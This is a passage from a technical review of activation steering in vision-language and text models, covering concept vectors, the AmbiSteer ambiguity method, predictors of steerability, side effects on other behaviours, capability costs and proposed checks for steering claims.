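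To explain the two peaks, Deng and colleagues compared the samples that peaked at layer 19 with those that peaked at layer 33. The groups did not differ clearly in the meanings of their target words or their concept vectors. But similarity in the first group fell in deeper layers, while in the second it stayed high and peaked at the end. They suggest that the model keeps refining some objects but discards others after recognising them, to free capacity for reasoning.

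Part of this difference comes from how the samples were grouped. Samples chosen because they peak at layer 19 will have a high average there even if the peaks are random. Repeating the comparison on new pictures of the same objects would remove this bias. The late peak may simply reflect how close layer 33 is to the output. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, so layer 33 is its last if the numbering starts at 0. A vector added there goes almost directly to the output matrix and can promote a word without affecting how the model processes the picture.

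### What subtracting a concept shows

Deng and colleagues also subtracted entity vectors, which made the model mention the object less often, especially in deep layers. This supports the view that the vector affects whether the model names the object. Unexpectedly, the score for the object's name rose, by a factor of 10⁶ to 10⁸ in deep layers. The researchers suggest that the model attends more to the image to recover the missing object.

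But they calculated this factor before softmax, as

$$\text{boost} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{steered}}}}{e^{z_{\text{original}}}}$$

where z is the score of the target word. If steering adds 15 to the score of every word, each word's boost is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, but no probability changes. A large boost therefore doesn't show that the model is closer to writing the word. Comparing the word's probability before and after steering would be more informative.

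To check that their vectors represent the intended concepts, Deng and colleagues compared the score change from adding a vector with the change from showing a picture that contains the concept. The ratio was between 0.78 and 0.97 in the four models in the table. This is limited evidence because the vector is itself the average difference between such pictures, so adding it should reproduce much of the average effect, particularly in late layers. The emotion vectors provide better evidence, since each one raised the scores of its own emotion's words the most. Deng and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

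A visual vector for auxiliary lines in geometry diagrams raised the scores of words such as "parallel" but not of words such as "connect". It didn't reliably improve the models' answers to geometry problems.

### Steering only when a question is ambiguous

A useful steering method should change an answer only when needed. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMBISTEER* with questions such as "What is the man holding?" about pictures that may show several men. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask which man is meant or give an answer for each. Otherwise, it should answer directly.

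They tested three VLMs on two datasets, ClearVQA for asking clarifying questions and AQuA for listing several answers. To make a steering vector, they presented an ambiguity-aware answer and an ordinary answer as options A and B, then averaged the difference in hidden states between choosing one and choosing the other. They added the vectors at layers 20 to 24.

When used as classifiers, the vectors separated the two kinds of answer with at least 99.2% accuracy in those layers. But steering alone made the models ask for clarification on fewer than 20% of ClearVQA's ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL-8B asked for it on 3% with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction in the prompt, and 92% with both.

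Combining the two also caused unnecessary questions and lists. Across both datasets, the models produced the ambiguity-aware behaviour on 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones. AmbiSteer therefore adds a linear classifier, trained on Qwen3-VL's hidden states, that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. The method adds the vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. This lowered the rates to 73.6% on ambiguous questions and 17.0% on clear ones. The table shows how often each version responded appropriately, with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions. The last column uses the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions.

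| Dataset and model | Prompt | Prompt and steering | AmbiSteer | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVQA, InternVL3.5-8B | 55.2% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 87.0% |
| ClearVQA, Molmo2-8B | 60.7% | 55.5% | 75.2% | 96.2% |
| ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0% | 51.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| AQuA, InternVL3.5-8B | 60.7% | 67.3% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| AQuA, Molmo2-8B | 66.0% | 55.5% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| AQuA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 81.2% |

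Riedler and colleagues emphasise the improvement in the average from 59.0% with prompting and steering to 77.0% with AmbiSteer. Prompting alone averages 61.6%, so adding steering without the classifier slightly lowered the average. The classifier makes the steering selective, and choosing the direction at random gave only 49% to 63%. The main comparison doesn't include a version that uses the classifier to decide when to add the instruction, without any steering. Such a version would show how much the vectors contribute.

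A model can give an appropriate kind of answer and still get facts wrong. A human annotator checked each model's AQuA answers to 50 ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 of the 50 answers listed several possibilities and were consistent with the picture, while another 9 to 16 listed several possibilities but contained factual errors.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Steering also works unevenly across concepts. *SteerVLM* (2025), which trains a small steering module for VLMs, reports that most methods, including its own, struggle with targets that have negative connotations. Predicting which vectors will work would save researchers from testing every one, but the larger studies of this question are text-only.

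Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six text models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability by how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the distance between the two groups of hidden states with their internal variation:

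$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu^+-\mu^-\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the groups' averages, and each Tr(Σ) is the sum of a group's variances over all coordinates. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the steering vector was closer to that direction when the ratio was higher. This suggests why separation helps, but the evidence from the real models is only correlational.

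AmbiSteer shows that high classification accuracy is not enough to predict whether steering will succeed. Suppose two groups have averages 6 apart and a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. A classifier can separate them with 99.9% accuracy, but their signal-to-noise ratio is only 36/8,192, or about 0.004. AmbiSteer's test was also harder because the models had to write an answer instead of choosing between two options.

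### Side effects on other behaviours

In text-only tests, steering towards one behaviour often changes dozens of others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 behaviours, including concision, refusal and disclosure of uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the 47 to 52 steering vectors per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

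Steering one behaviour had significant side effects on about 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the effects. Steering along it made answers longer and more explanatory in one direction and terse in the other.

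Two traits can also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict this difference. None of the similarity measures Ong and colleagues tried explained more than 23% of the variation.

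They developed a better forecast using only unsteered text. A linear map W, fitted to ordinary text, estimates how a steering vector v changes by the time it reaches a later layer, and a linear probe r detects the other behaviour there:

$$\text{predicted side effect} = (Wv)\cdot r$$

For the strongest tenth of the predicted effects, the forecast gave the correct direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted their size less accurately.

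### The cost in quality and ability

Prompting is a strong competitor to steering in text models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 15 measures of success, side effects and reliability. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing larger side effects overall.

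The table shows three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B with English prompts. A-PSR learns a vector and sets its strength for each token. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

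A-PSR achieved an effect that the prompt did not, but with worse side effects. The basic method, which subtracts one average from another, did worse than prompting on all three measures. When Yang and colleagues tested prompts in four other languages, 11 of the 13 methods lost more relevance, although most still expressed the concept about as strongly.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much a text model can be steered without losing more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks. He tested seven behaviours in both directions on four models, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, he chose the layer and steering strength on one set of questions and tested them unchanged on another.

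Steering changed behaviour almost as much on new questions as before, with an average gain of 0.124 compared with 0.125. The effect on ability was less consistent. With the 1-point limit, only 24 combinations allowed any steering, and 9 of those passed the new tests of both behaviour and ability. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed, and with the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did.

The 1-point test is very strict because it uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the interval extends to about −1.1 points, so this harmless vector fails.

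Settings that passed could still damage other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Free-form answers also showed a problem that the multiple-choice tests had not revealed. A judge gave unsteered answers an average hallucination score of 1.86 out of 4, and steering either towards or away from hallucination raised it to about 2.08.

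The size of the loss depends on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three steering methods on the text model Llama-3.3-70B, and the most robust one kept the model's MMLU score within about 3 points of the original.

### What carries over to vision-language models

Steering probably has the same kinds of side effects with images as with text, because a VLM's language model processes both types of token in the same residual stream. Ong and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B with text, and Deng and colleagues steered the same model with images. Changes in answer length matter especially for CHAIR, because its scores depend on caption length.

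These numbers from text models may not hold for VLMs. Some VLM methods add vectors to image tokens, which often change direction less than text tokens do. The text tests also leave out abilities that steering could damage in a VLM, such as reading signs or locating objects. Prompting's advantage may be smaller too, because an instruction can specify a style but not the contents of a picture the model has misread.

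Two of the text-only findings have partial counterparts in VLMs. AmbiSteer also reports that prompting usually has a stronger effect than steering alone. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) tested whether a vector's direction matters by adding reasoning vectors from text models to two VLMs, then repeating the test with random vectors of the same length at the same layers.

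| Model | Unsteered | Random vector | Reasoning vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.6 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

The random vectors did not reproduce the gains in average accuracy, and they lowered one of InternVL2.5's six benchmark scores from 65.6 to 58.4. This experiment supports the idea that direction matters, but it didn't test side effects across many behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that steering in VLMs was still underexplored.

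### Checks for a steering claim

Four checks address the main alternative explanations for a successful steering result:

1. **Held-out data.** Researchers should fix the vector, layer and strength before the final test, as Raj did. If they claim that steering improves written answers, the test should include free-form text, because multiple-choice results may not carry over.
2. **Random vectors of equal norm.** These should go into the same layers and token positions as the real vector. One random vector isn't enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a text-only study, a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. If a method adapts its strength to the input, the random vectors need the same adaptation, since *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that even random directions can steer text models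 this way. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore sets each vector's strength so that all of them change the model's predictions on neutral prompts equally.
3. **Unrelated tasks.** The tests should include abilities that researchers did not use to choose the strength. For a VLM, these could include reading text and locating objects, along with caption length and the share of real objects mentioned.
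4. **A prompting baseline.** Researchers should put comparable effort into writing an instruction for the same goal, then test prompting and steering separately and together. If the method also uses a classifier to decide when to steer, the same classifier should decide when to add the instruction.
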